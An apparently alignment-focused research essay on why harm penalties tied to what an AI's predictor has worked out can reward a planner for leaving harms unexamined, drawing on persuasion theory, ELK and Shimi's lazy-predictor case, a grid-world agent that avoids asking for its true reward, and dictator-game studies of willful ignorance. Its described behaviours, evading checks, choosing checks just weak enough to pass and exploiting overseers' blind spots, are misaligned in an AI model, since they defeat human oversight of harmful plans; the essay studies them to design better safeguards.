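Kamenica and Gentzkow give a general condition for when gathering information benefits the person who gathers it. In their model, a sender chooses which investigation to conduct and must report the result honestly to a receiver, who then acts on it. In the vault case, the planner is the sender and the penalty rule is the receiver. The honesty requirement corresponds to a computed-conclusions guarantee that works perfectly.

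The method is to plot the sender's payoff against the receiver's probability, then draw the lowest concave curve, meaning one that never bends upward, that never falls below the plot. The sender gains from some investigation exactly when this curve lies above the plot at the starting probability. The sender does best to reveal nothing if the payoff is itself concave, and to reveal everything if it is convex, meaning that it never bends downward.

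Under the expected-harm penalty, the payoff falls in a straight line from 15 points to zero as the probability of harm rises from 0% to 15%. Above 15% it stays at zero, because the system drops the plan. This shape is convex, so a full check is best. A threshold penalty that counts any probability above 50% as a conclusion of harm gives a payoff of 15 up to 50% and zero above it. At 10% the system already has the highest payoff available, so no check can raise it, and any check that might push the probability past 50% lowers the expected payoff.

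Choosing a better threshold doesn't solve this. With these numbers, people should accept an unchecked plan if its probability of harm is below 15% and reject it if the probability is higher, so a threshold of exactly 15% gives the right decision for the information the system has. But the unchecked plan has a 10% probability of harm, so it still passes and scores 15, and the system still loses 1.5 points by checking.

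If the starting probability is above the threshold, looking can be profitable, but a full check isn't the most profitable kind. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor faces a judge who convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Only 30% of defendants are guilty, so a full investigation convicts 30%. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing exactly how the investigation works.

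The same arithmetic applies to plans with a 70% chance of harm and a threshold of 50%. A full check clears 30% of them. A check that misses three in seven of the harmful plans clears 60%, and half of those it clears are harmful. The system has checked the plans and reported honestly, but it has used a check just good enough to get them through.

This example assumes that the rule adjusts for the quality of the check, as the judge does. A rule that treated every clean result alike would be easier to pass, since a check that detects nothing would be enough. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite the US Supreme Court case *Brady v. Maryland*, which requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favors the accused. In their model, prosecutors fully comply with this requirement but still choose which tests to order.

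Operations researchers encountered the same problem in the 1970s with chance-constrained programming, which looks for the best plan subject to a limit on the probability of failure. That limit works much like a threshold penalty. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, constructed an example in which information has negative value and perfect information is worse than a sample. The threshold scores in the table above likewise fall from 15 to 14.25 to 13.5 as the check improves.

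*A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* and other papers disputed whether this was a real dilemma. One attempt to fix it replaced the limit with a utility function, and information then no longer had negative value. But a 1987 reply, *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”*, argues that this produced a different problem and didn't refute Blau's example. Similarly, an expected-harm penalty removes the reward for ignorance by replacing the threshold penalty, so developers who keep the threshold still reward ignorance.

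### When an unexamined risk counts as zero

The expected-harm penalty needs a probability even for risks that the system hasn't examined. Suppose the predictor has never considered the corridor and has no probability for the guard's death. If the training code treats the missing number as zero, the unchecked gas plan receives no penalty. In the 15-point example, the system then earns 15 points if it doesn't look and 13.5 if it does, the same as under the threshold penalty.

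Calibration doesn't rule this out, because a predictor can be calibrated on all the forecasts it makes and still fail to make others. The predictor's loss also doesn't correct a probability of zero for a death that no camera will record.

Skyrms describes an extension of Good's theorem to people who think about a subject without observing anything new. Good called probabilities that change in this way "dynamic". The extension fits the vault case because the predictor's inputs already include the floor plan and the roster. The theorem still holds, provided that the thinker's present probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to have after thinking. A predictor that puts the probability of the guard's death at zero until it considers the corridor, and at 10% on average afterwards, doesn't meet this condition.

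But the charge for an unexamined risk doesn't have to be exact. Suppose the rule charges unexamined plans as if the probability of harm were r, while the true probability is q. Not looking earns v − rL and looking earns (1 − q)v, so looking is better whenever r is greater than qv/L. In the example that threshold is 1.5%, so the rule could understate the true 10% risk by a factor of six and a free check would still be worthwhile.

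The minimum charge rises with the probability of harm. For a plan with a 50% chance of harm, r has to exceed 7.5%, so a flat charge of 5% would encourage the system to check the 10% plan but not the 50% one. Any resources the check uses raise the minimum further. A developer also has to set the charge without knowing q.

### An agent that doesn't ask

The closest formal work on artificial agents is about agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The first answer determines which reward the child will receive. In the paper's small grid world, reaching a pile of money is worth 10 points to a banker, and reaching a stethoscope is worth 1 point to a doctor. Every turn subtracts 0.1 points. Until the agent asks a parent,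 its reward is an even mixture of the banker's and the doctor's.

In one version, both parents would answer "doctor". The agent learned to go straight to the money without asking either of them. Its nominal score was 4.9, which is half of 10, minus the 0.1 cost of one turn. Its true score, by the parents' standard, was −0.1, whereas going straight to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9. Asking would have removed the banker half of the mixture, so the agent got a higher nominal score by not asking.

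Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the agent's actions can't change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. This process was riggable, because not asking gave an even mixture and asking gave the doctor's reward for certain. A threshold penalty is riggable in the same sense. A system that runs the 15-point plan regardless scores 15 on average if it doesn't look and 5 if it does. Under a calibrated expected-harm penalty, it averages 5 either way. Counting unexamined risks as zero makes the penalty riggable again.

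Their work also shows that getting the average right isn't enough. In another version of the grid, each parent was equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, and the researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. The process was unriggable, but the agent asked the father because he stood closer. It expected 5.2 points but earned 2.45 when scored by the mother's answer, while an agent that asked the mother earned 5.0.

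A harm check could fail in a similar way if it reported harm for a random 10% of plans, regardless of which are dangerous, and the penalty treated its reports as true. The average penalty would be correct, and a system that dropped every flagged plan would score 13.5. But people would gain only 4.5 points on average, less than the 5 they would get with no check. The probability of harm assigned after the check has to depend on the facts about each plan.

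Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the reward by what a fixed policy would have learned. In the grid, the agent's reward depends on what the mother would say if asked, whether or not the agent asks her. The equivalent for harm would be to penalize each plan for whatever a specified check would find, even if the system never runs that check. They caution that people must settle a great deal rigorously in advance for such a process, and that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

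Economists have found a related effect that doesn't depend on penalizing knowledge. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies a model by Aghion and Tirole in which an agent gathers information and a principal can overrule its choice. If the principal also has the information needed to intervene, the agent has less reason to learn about its environment. The principal may do better by staying uninformed, as a commitment not to interfere. The paper describes the implications for highly strategic AI as speculative. Keeping people uninformed would also be a poor remedy for the vault, where the reporter exists to let them veto a plan that would kill the guard.

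The grid experiment is better evidence that the incentive exists than of how often real systems would respond to it, because the researchers designed the rewards to expose the problem. It also shows that an agent can avoid asking without intending to evade anything. The agent learned by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation by trial and error, and it avoided asking because not asking had the higher estimated value. This finding should carry over to any planner that can choose whether to run a check and is trained on a score that falls when it runs one. The result is harder to extend to the predictor, which would have to leave out a step of its own reasoning, whereas the agent only had to avoid walking to a square.

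## Whether a capable predictor can leave a harm unworked

The argument so far assumes that a predictor can forecast a plan's results well without working out that the plan would kill someone. That may seem implausible for a strong predictor, and the 2021 ELK report contains an argument against this assumption.

### Why a correct forecast implies some knowledge

Suppose a thief puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, then takes the diamond. The predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, because otherwise it couldn't have forecast the picture once the camera stopped showing the room.

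They illustrate this with a predictor that uses a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. A variable might be as broad as whether the diamond is in the room or as narrow as the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the variables for the video so far and the planned actions, calculates the joint probabilities of all the others, and uses these to predict what the camera will probably show next. If it predicts that the video will show a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, those probabilities have to include the tampering. The three researchers expect real predictors to be messier, but still to use something like this for parts of the world.

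An appendix to their report adds that concealment takes effort. A camera pointed at a moving picture could show almost anything, so it shows an ordinary scene only if someone made the picture look right. A predictor that forecasts an ordinary scene from a plan using such a picture has to account for that effort somehow.

Both arguments need the hidden fact to affect the forecast, and the guard's death in the gas plan doesn't. Let a stand for the actions, h for what happens inside the vault, y for the video and g for whether the guard lives. If g depends on h but has no effect on y, then

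P(y | a) = Σₕ P(h | a) P(y | h) Σ_g P(g | h) = Σₕ P(h | a) P(y | h),

because the chances that the guard lives and dies add up to 1 whatever happens in the vault. A predictor with no variable for the guard makes exactly the same forecasts.

The predictor in the Bayes net example would still calculate the guard's fate if its network included the guard, since it works out the probabilities of every variable. Christiano and colleagues also describe a predictor for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. It tracks the probabilities of whole histories of the grid, although people see only the number of live cells in large blocks. A vault predictor that simulated every atom in the building would likewise compute the guard's death, but it would require too much computation to run. Any predictor that is practical to run has to leave things out, and the guard can be one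 of them.

### Harm as a means and harm as a by-product

A harm is a means if the plan gets its result through the harm, and a by-product if the plan would get the same result without it. If the guard in the corridor wore a breathing mask and survived, the gas plan would protect the diamond just as well and produce the same video, so the guard's death is a by-product.

The same death can be a means in another plan. Suppose the plan works only because the guard suffocates before opening the vault door and letting the gas out. A predictor that didn't work out the suffocation would forecast an open door and thieves walking in. So the seriousness of a harm doesn't determine whether an accurate predictor has to compute it.

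In an example from Christiano and colleagues that combines the two, a robber tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will go through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. They use the example to show that a bad reporter could answer early, as soon as it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe. The predictor has to work out the tampering to forecast the video, but it doesn't have to work out the theft, because after the tampering the video is the same whether or not the robber takes the diamond. If the robber's fake screen later rips in view of the camera, the theft affects the video again, and the predictor has to work out what is behind the screen.

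An accurate forecast is therefore good evidence that the predictor has represented the tampering, but much weaker evidence that it has represented what the tampering hides.

### The lazy predictor

*Is ELK enough?*, which Adam Shimi posted in February 2022 after joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, turns this gap into a counterexample. The post examines whether the direct translator, if researchers had it, would always answer correctly when people ask if the diamond is in the vault.

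Shimi first considers plans that tamper with every sensor in a way the sensors can't reveal. The sensors then receive the data they would have recorded if the vault had done nothing. Shimi calls this going into the matrix. Nothing in these plans ever undoes the tampering, but anything else can happen. In some plans a thief takes the diamond, and in others it stays where it is.

Shimi's lazy predictor tracks only one diamond, whereas a thorough predictor would track both the real one and the one in the fake footage. Once the tampering starts, the real diamond no longer affects what the sensors will show, so the predictor can stop tracking it. It still has to forecast the diamond in the footage, which behaves exactly as the real one would have if the vault had done nothing, so it reuses its model of the real diamond for the fake one. The direct translator uses this variable to report on the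 diamond, so it answers "Yes" for every plan in the set, including those in which the thief has left with the real diamond.

Such a predictor is somewhat more efficient than the thorough one and predicts just as well, so a worst-case analysis has to include it, though Shimi doesn't argue that it is likely.

People can still catch these plans by asking whether anyone has tampered with the sensors. The lazy predictor can leave the real diamond out of its prediction only because it has worked out that the sensors will never show the room again, so the direct translator should report the tampering. Shimi is worried that a plain question about the diamond was not enough and that people had to ask a more general one about the sensors.

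That question doesn't help in the post's other case either, where the plans build a "child" AI that is strictly smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't forecast what the child will do, but it can forecast that the sensors will show what they would have shown if the vault had done nothing. Shimi compares this to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, whose next move you can't predict although you can predict that you will lose. A lazy predictor might therefore stop tracking events once the child exists, including whether the child tampers with the sensors. People would have to ask a more general question, such as whether the plan builds an AI that could tamper with the sensors. Shimi leaves the next step as an exercise and concludes that there may be many such cases, though each seems to have a revealing question.

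The child-AI case isn't a clear case of uncomputed harm. If the predictor could never work out what the child will do, a theft by the child is closer to an unforeseeable harm than an uncomputed one. But it could presumably work out that a theft was possible, and it might skip even that.

General questions are less useful against the gas plan, because nobody tampers with anything. The predictor probably represents the leak, since the amount of gas left in the vault affects how soon the thieves give up. So people could ask whether the plan has effects outside the cameras' view, and the reporter could truthfully say yes. But that is true of almost every plan, even one that only switches on a ventilation fan, so using a question general enough to catch the gas plan would also mean rejecting most harmless ones.

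Theories of prediction treat it as ideal for a model to leave out whatever its forecast doesn't need. *Computational Mechanics* and *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) describe the smallest model that predicts a process as well as possible. It groups together all pasts that lead to the same forecast. Suppose two versions of the vault's input differ only in whether the roster lists a guard in the corridor. If the forecast video is the same, the smallest model puts both versions in one group, so it keeps no record of the roster entry or the guard. *Constrained latent state modeling* (2026) describes corresponding aims for a learned model, whose internal state should keep whatever it needs to predict future observations and otherwise be as compact as possible.

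The same work presents these aims as a trade-off that training can only encourage, and real networks keep plenty of information they don't need. The theory shows that a perfect predictor could omit the guard, but it doesn't show how often a trained predictor would.

### Exploiting what the predictor doesn't know

One commenter on *Is ELK enough?* quoted ARC's guarantee and agreed that a system could give false answers about things it doesn't know. But the commenter objected that the system also couldn't use those things to carry out a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is in a position to turn on people. The commenter asked how either of Shimi's stories would lead to disaster, and why the system in the child-AI case hadn't applied safety techniques when building the child.

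Shimi replied that the post separates the planner from the predictor, as ELK does. The planner could then prepare the treacherous turn without the predictor working it out, although the predictor could do so if needed.

The commenter had pictured a different design, in which one large network does most of the computation and three small parts draw on it to predict, plan and report. The hope is that nearly all the relevant knowledge sits in the shared network, where the reporter can access it. The commenter thought a separate planner was "so obviously doomed" from a worst-case perspective, because it has information the predictor lacks about how and why the actions were chosen. The commenter compared this to plagiarism, which is easy to commit but hard to detect from the text alone. Shimi came to see the post as basically a hardness result for ELK without access to the planner.

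The two largely agreed once they had specified the design. A system whose parts share everything can't deliberately exploit a fact that none of them represents, but a planner can exploit a fact that only the predictor lacks.

Neither position covers the gas plan very well, because the plan can succeed without anyone exploiting the guard's death. A brute-force planner keeps a plan that scored well without working out why it did. A shopper who always buys the cheapest toaster will tend to end up with thin insulation, even without ever having heard of insulation. In the same way, a planner can keep choosing plans that skip the evacuation even though no part of the system has represented the guard.

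A related question in the thread was why a planner that chooses plans by what an honest reporter says would favor plans that look good to the predictor but are secretly bad. The questioner suggested that the problem might be a Goodhart effect on the predictor's own understanding of the situation. The commenter replied that they hadn't had this method of choosing plans in mind, but that the same objection would apply if the planner drew up several plans and executed the one the reporter approved, because the planner would still know why it had chosen those actions and the predictor wouldn't.

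Sharing knowledge between the planner and the reporter would help when the planner has represented the harm, but not when the harm is a by-product that neither has worked out.

### What greater capability would remove

A predictor can leave a harm uncomputed because the harm doesn't affect the loss, takes too much computation to work out, or happens after the forecast ends or outside what anyone asks about. Greater capability helps with some of these conditions much more than others.

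Greater capability helps a predictor most when it would otherwise lack the computation to work out a harm. A predictor that can't trace gas through a building might do so easily with ten times the computation. But a more capable planner will also propose plans whose effects are harder to trace, and the child-AI case is an extreme example. If the planner improves as fast as the predictor, the share of harms that take too much computation to work out won't necessarily fall.

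The guard's fate doesn't affect the video, however much computation the predictor has. More computation might even let the predictor skip steps that a weaker one would need. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term forecasts from unfamiliar principles of sociology, without referring to what individual people believe or prefer. A predictor without those principles might have to model the individuals. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose.

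A broader training loss would help more. If the predictor also has to forecast tomorrow's roster, the guards' radio calls and the local news, a death changes all of them. Models trained on many kinds of data have such a loss, and deaths are usually recorded soon. This would be less reliable for harms that leave fewer records, such as a slight decline in lung function among people who work near the vault.

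A better argument for the capable predictor is that it may have to model the guard to find out that the guard doesn't matter. A guard who noticed the gas might raise an alarm and bring colleagues into the camera's view. One predictor might rule this out by computing that the guard will collapse first, which is the harm. Another might ignore the corridor because events there rarely affected the video in training. The first predictor will be right more often in unusual cases, so training on enough of them should favor it. How strongly training favors it depends on how often people in corridors have affected what the cameras recorded.

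The most relevant theorem comes from Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*. They proved that any agent that does nearly as well as possible on a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. Their method recovers the model from the agent's choices alone, by asking it to pursue either of two goals and seeing which it goes for. If P is the true probability that an action leads to some result, the recovered probability is off by at most

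√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the number of sub-goals the agent can achieve in sequence and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible.

For an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the model's error is about 7.5 percentage points for an event with a 50% chance. For an event with a 1% chance, it is about 1.5 points, which is more than the probability itself, so the theorem allows a model that treats the event as impossible. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 points for the 1% event, the agent would have to handle sequences of about 22,000 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues point out that imperfect agents needn't learn rare transitions.

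The theorem makes it harder to believe that a very capable agent doesn't understand what inert gas does to people. But it concerns only that general knowledge, not whether the agent works out that this plan will kill this guard. It also assumes that the agent observes the whole environment and can get from any state to any other. Death violates the second assumption because no action can bring the guard back.

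*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model. But no method of this kind could recover a fact that never affects what the agent sees or what anyone asks it to achieve, because the same choices would be right in two worlds that differ only in that fact.

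Longer horizons help, since Richens and colleagues' bound tightens as sequences of goals get longer. They also proved that nothing about the environment's probabilities can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only at goals it must reach immediately after its first action. If the vault's forecast ran for a week instead of an hour, the guard's absence would probably show up. But some harms take much longer to appear. Christiano and colleagues describe people who breathe a slightly altered atmosphere and have no obvious problem at first but gradually start behaving abnormally. By the time the effects matter, they may be too subtle for an outside observer to recognize as harm.

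The choice of questions depends more on people than on the predictor. If people ask only about the diamond, nothing prompts the system to consider the guard. Asking about the guard helps only if the predictor has already worked out the answer or the system has time to work it out. ARC's limit on running time mostly rules out long investigations.

### Are these just ordinary mistakes?

Uncomputed harms can reasonably be treated as ordinary forecasting errors if the predictor's omissions have nothing to do with why the planner chose the plan. Chosen plans would then have overlooked harms about as often as other plans do. Every planner overlooks things, and ARC never required the reporter to report more than the predictor had worked out. The remedy would be a better predictor.

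Experiments with learned world models suggest that this often isn't true of forecasting errors. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) studied planners that rely on a model's forecasts of image features. It calls a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach its goal but it fails when carried out. With the standard planner, longer planning made the model more confident and the plan worse. On one task, the adversarial plans repeatedly exploited a specific flaw in the training data, where position labels disagreed with the images. Scores based on the model's own predictions couldn't separate these plans from genuine ones, because the planner had already optimized the predictions to look successful.

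*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains how this can happen. The model learns from expert behavior, but the planner adjusts its actions only to improve the predicted result, even if no expert would act that way. The model then has to predict situations that were rare or absent in its training data, where its errors are large. Small errors also add up as the forecast gets longer. The size of the effect probably depends on the planner, since other researchers have described one widely used planner, which repeatedly samples plans near the best ones so far, as comparatively robust to model errors.

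Unlike these failures, the gas plan is a genuine plan by the definition in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, because it protects the diamond exactly as predicted. An error that makes a failing plan look successful raises the plan's score directly, so a search for high scores will tend to find such errors. An overlooked death doesn't raise the score by itself, and it becomes more common among high-scoring plans only if the precautions that would prevent it reduce performance, as clearing the corridor does.

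On the other hand, false forecasts are easier to correct. When a plan fails, developers can see the failure and retrain the model on what happened. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* proposes roughly this remedy. Retraining on the vault's footage, however, would teach the predictor nothing about the guard, because the footage matched the forecast.

The filter also selects for plans whose harm is a by-product. Suppose that of 1,000 harmful plans, 500 work only because someone gets hurt, and the other 500 hurt someone as a by-product. An accurate predictor computes the harm in all of the first 500, because its forecasts depend on it, and in 400 of the rest. The filter then catches 90% of the harmful plans, and all 100 that pass involve by-product harm, compared with about 50 if the misses were random. Developers who tested the filter only on cases like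 the fake diamond, where the forecast depends on the hidden fact, would measure a 100% detection rate even though the filter misses one in five by-product harms.

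## Experiments on people who may choose not to know

Under a threshold penalty, a planner scores higher if it never finds out that a plan is harmful. Similarly, someone who would feel guilty about hurting a stranger knowingly, but not unknowingly, has a reason not to find out whether an action would do so. Economists have studied such avoidance for about two decades, mostly with variations on a single experiment.

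### Six dollars or five

*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) used a dictator game, in which one participant (the dictator) decides how much money they and an anonymous recipient will get. Option A paid the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, while option B paid each of them $5. When dictators could see all the payoffs, 74% chose B, giving up $1 so that the recipient would get $4 more.

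Other dictators played a version in which they saw only their own payoffs. A coin flip had decided whether the recipient's payoffs stayed as they were or swapped places:

| Option | Dictator gets | Recipient gets, if interests conflict | Recipient gets, if interests align |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

The dictators knew about the coin flip but not the result. Before choosing, they could click a button to see the recipient's payoffs for free. Only 56% clicked it, according to *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game*. Among dictators whose interests conflicted with the recipient's, 37% chose B, half the share who chose it in the first version. Three quarters of those who had clicked chose B, and none of those who hadn't.

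The formula for what a system gains under a threshold penalty by not looking, q(v − w), also fits this game. Clicking is free, but the chance of a conflict is one half, and a dictator who responds to a conflict by choosing B loses $1. Such a dictator therefore gains an average of 50 cents by not clicking, earning $6 instead of $5.50. The recipient gets an average of $3 if this dictator doesn't click and $5 if the dictator does.

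A click still takes some effort and delays the payment slightly. People also tend to judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, so not clicking may feel more acceptable than refusing to know. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009), a comment on the original paper, removed these differences by having each dictator open one of two folders. One folder showed the recipient's payoffs and the other hid them, and the experimenters couldn't tell who had opened which. Fifty-three percent of dictators opened the folder that hid the payoffs. When interests conflicted, 22% of dictators chose B, compared with 78% when all payoffs were visible. With only 54 participants, half of them recipients, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference was statistically significant.

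### Larger samples

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this kind. Forty percent of participants avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect someone else. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. According to the British Psychological Society, eight of the 22 articles analysed were unpublished, so the result is less likely to come from journals' preference for striking findings.

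Other large experiments have found even more avoidance. Exley and Kessler (2023) ran six studies with 6,421 participants in total for *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*. Between 62% and 73% of participants in the standard game didn't look. Five of the studies measured how much the chance to stay ignorant increased selfish choices. The increases ranged from 7 to 28 percentage points, and all but the smallest were statistically significant. *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans* reports that about two thirds of American partisans didn't look. The chance to stay ignorant increased selfish choices by about 21 points when the recipient supported the opposing party and by about 32 points when the recipient supported the dictator's own party.

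*No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* describes a bribery experiment in which the effect didn't appear. The paper notes that taking the largest bribe may not always violate a strong norm, in which case people have less need for an excuse.

### Why people don't look

People who don't look usually choose selfishly, but we can learn little from this about why they didn't look. As tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) point out in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, dictators who stay ignorant have no plausible reason to choose the option that pays them less. They will take the $6 whether they wanted an excuse or just didn't bother to click.

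Grossman and van der Weele (2017), in *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions*, developed the theory that people want an excuse. In their account, people care about what their choices reveal about themselves. Dictators who see a conflict and take the $6 anyway learn something unflattering, but if they never look, they can keep believing that they would have chosen $5 each had they known.

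Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, by Vu and Leib, reports pooled results from experiments in which people could choose whether to learn how their decision would affect someone else. Of every 100 people, 60 looked, and 36% of those still took the larger payment at the other person's expense. That leaves 38 who chose generously, compared with 55 of every 100 people who were told automatically. If looking doesn't itself change what people choose, roughly 17 of the 40 who didn't look would have been generous had they been told.

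The other 23 would have been selfish anyway, so they had no use for the information. This is the simplest explanation for not looking, but it doesn't account for the other 17. It also fits poorly with a finding in *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior*, Epperson and Gerster's laboratory and university canteen study of meat from intensive farms. People who preferred to avoid evidence about farming practices responded especially strongly when they got it, although the response disappeared within two weeks.

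Vu and Leib tested whether people avoid information deliberately. People who chose to look were seven percentage points more likely to be generous than people who received the information automatically. If people failed to look only because of laziness or confusion, the two groups should have behaved alike. Vu and Leib conclude that people stay ignorant at least partly to avoid judging themselves. But the same difference would appear if selfish people skipped information they had no use for. A mixture of inattentive and selfish people could produce all of these pooled results without anyone wanting an excuse.

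Separating these explanations requires a version of the game in which an excuse would be worthless. Grossman and van der Weele varied when people could get the information, for example by offering it only after the choice. As Exley and Kessler (2021) explain in an earlier version of their paper, results of this kind can support a theory of self-image but can't show how much avoidance self-image causes, because information that arrives after the choice is also less useful.

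Exley and Kessler instead gave the dictator's payment to a third person. The payoffs, information and screens stayed the same, but participants could no longer be selfish, so they had no selfishness to hide from themselves. Still, 41% to 56% of them didn't look. Comparing these rates with those in the standard game, Exley and Kessler attribute between 14% and 34% of the avoidance in each study to concerns about image.

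In another of their versions, both payments went to the person choosing, so looking could only help. By the payoffs in that study, it would have raised average earnings from 90 cents to $1.05, but 55% didn't look. Inattention, laziness or confusion can explain this result, but wanting an excuse can't.

Avoidance also depends on how the experiment presents the choice. In the standard game used by Exley and Kessler, participants could pick A, pick B or ask for the information, all on one screen. When participants first had to decide whether to look, avoidance fell from 65% to 21%. This drop could partly reflect self-image, since an explicit refusal might feel more shameful than skipping a step. But avoidance also fell, from 45% to 20%, in a version where the money went to two other people and the first person's payment was fixed. Larson and Capra's folders also forced an explicit decision,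 yet about half of their dictators chose ignorance. Their small sample may explain the discrepancy.

tho Pesch and colleagues looked at the same people in several situations. Over ten days, 878 participants made choices with full information and choices in which they could leave some payoffs hidden. When their own money was at stake against a donation to charity, 23% stayed ignorant. When they divided money between two charities, 20% did. Even when the only question was which option gave a charity more, with no downside, 13% didn't look.

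The individual patterns give a better idea of people's reasons. Of the decisions to stay ignorant when the participant's own money was at stake:

- 41% came from people who stayed ignorant only in that situation. About half of these people were generous when they had full information and selfish when they could avoid it, which is what excuse-seeking predicts. They account for 21% of the decisions.
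- 33% came from people who stayed ignorant in every situation, which suggests inattention.
- 19% came from people who also stayed ignorant when choosing between charities, but not when one option was clearly better. They may dislike making tradeoffs, even when they have nothing to gain.

tho Pesch and colleagues inferred these motives from a few choices per person, so the percentages are approximate. Some of the switching was probably noise, since 3% of participants were selfish with full information and generous when they could avoid it, the reverse of the 17% who fit the usual pattern.

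Their estimate of 21% falls within Exley and Kessler's range, but the agreement is partly coincidence. Applying Exley and Kessler's subtraction to the new data gives only 9%. This method is accurate only if people's other reasons for not looking are equally common in both situations. But some participants stayed ignorant only when dividing money between charities, and they were unusually generous. They may have preferred to leave a choice between fairness and efficiency to chance. Including them in the subtraction understates the role of excuses.

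Some people therefore do seem to avoid information to give themselves an excuse, but this probably explains a minority of the cases in which people don't look. The evidence that ignorance makes choices more selfish is much stronger than the evidence that people choose ignorance so that they can act selfishly.

### How observers assign blame

People can also use ignorance as an excuse to others. Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2025), in *A framework for blaming willful ignorance*, reviewed experiments in which participants judged someone who had caused harm. Participants put less blame on people who had avoided finding out than on people who had known, but more than on people who were innocently ignorant.

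The review proposes three inferences that could explain this middle position. First, observers may infer that someone who avoided information already suspected the answer. Second, they may infer that the person would have gone ahead anyway. In one experiment, participants read about a CEO who launched a harmful product. If the CEO had chosen not to know, participants thought it more likely that the CEO would have launched the product even with full knowledge. Third, observers draw conclusions about the person's character. In another experiment, participants expected willfully ignorant defendants to steal in a game about dividing money and unsuspecting defendants to share fairly.

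Blame also depends on why the person didn't know. Observers are more lenient if finding out would have been expensive, or if the person had shown that they wanted to know. Deliberate avoidance also has less effect on blame when observers are told what the person would have done with full knowledge.

Blame for avoiding knowledge might be enough to make people look, even if it is milder than blame for knowing, just as a penalty that understates unexamined risks can still make a check worthwhile if the check takes no effort. This works only if observers can tell who looked, and Larson and Capra's recipients couldn't. The legal doctrine of willful blindness goes further by treating some people who avoided knowledge as if they had it.

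Ordinary judgments of blame would be lenient toward a system that chose the gas plan. Nothing in the system indicated that the guard would die, and the filter would have rejected the plan if the predictor had worked out the death. By the standards in Kirfel and colleagues' review, this looks more like innocent ignorance than willful ignorance, even if the search had favored such plans because the predictor overlooked their harm.

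### From dictators to planners

The dictators all knew from the instructions that option A had a 50% chance of hurting the recipient, and they had an immediate way to find out whether it would. Their position was like that of the grid-world agent that could have asked a parent and didn't. A predictor that has never considered the service corridor hasn't identified a question to avoid, so the experiments offer little evidence about how training would affect it.

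Making people look at inconvenient information may also change how they avoid the truth. The review *Partial ignorance* proposes that people who can't avoid such information altogether limit their exposure to it, seek out information that contradicts it, or interpret it in self-serving ways. A planner required to run some check could likewise learn to prefer a weak one, though not to protect a self-image.

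The largest gap is that the experimenters didn't apply selection by keeping the highest earners and replacing the rest. Participants brought their own motives and habits to the laboratory. Repetition alone didn't make people more ignorant in tho Pesch and colleagues' study, where participants became less likely to avoid information in later rounds, although less generous and less conscientious people were also more likely to drop out.

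Suppose an experimenter repeatedly kept the dictators who earned the most under the original payoffs. Generous dictators who look earn $5.50 on average, while selfish dictators who look earn $6, as does everyone who takes option A without looking. Selection would remove the generous dictators who look, but it wouldn't favor dictators who don't look over selfish ones who do. If a rule also barred dictators from choosing A after seeing a conflict, those who looked would earn at most $5.50 on average, and only those who didn't look could average $6. Selection would then favor not looking, whether a dictator wanted an excuse or had failed to notice the button. None of these experiments combined such a rule with selection, so they don't test whether ignorance would spread without a motive to avoid knowing.

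## Laws that punish knowledge and what they did to inquiry

Companies resemble a system under selection more closely than participants in dictator-game experiments do, because companies tend to keep practices that make money, whether or not anyone remembers why they began. Some laws also attach penalties or duties to what a company knows, much as a computed-conclusions guarantee does for an AI system. If these laws discourage people from investigating, the legal record may contain signs of it.

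### Deliberate ignorance in court

The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Jewell* (1976) concerned a man who drove a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. A stranger in a Tijuana bar had offered him $100 to drive the car north. Federal law punished "knowingly" bringing in drugs, and Jewell testified that he didn't know the marijuana was there. Some evidence suggested that he knew about the compartment and had avoided finding out what was in it.

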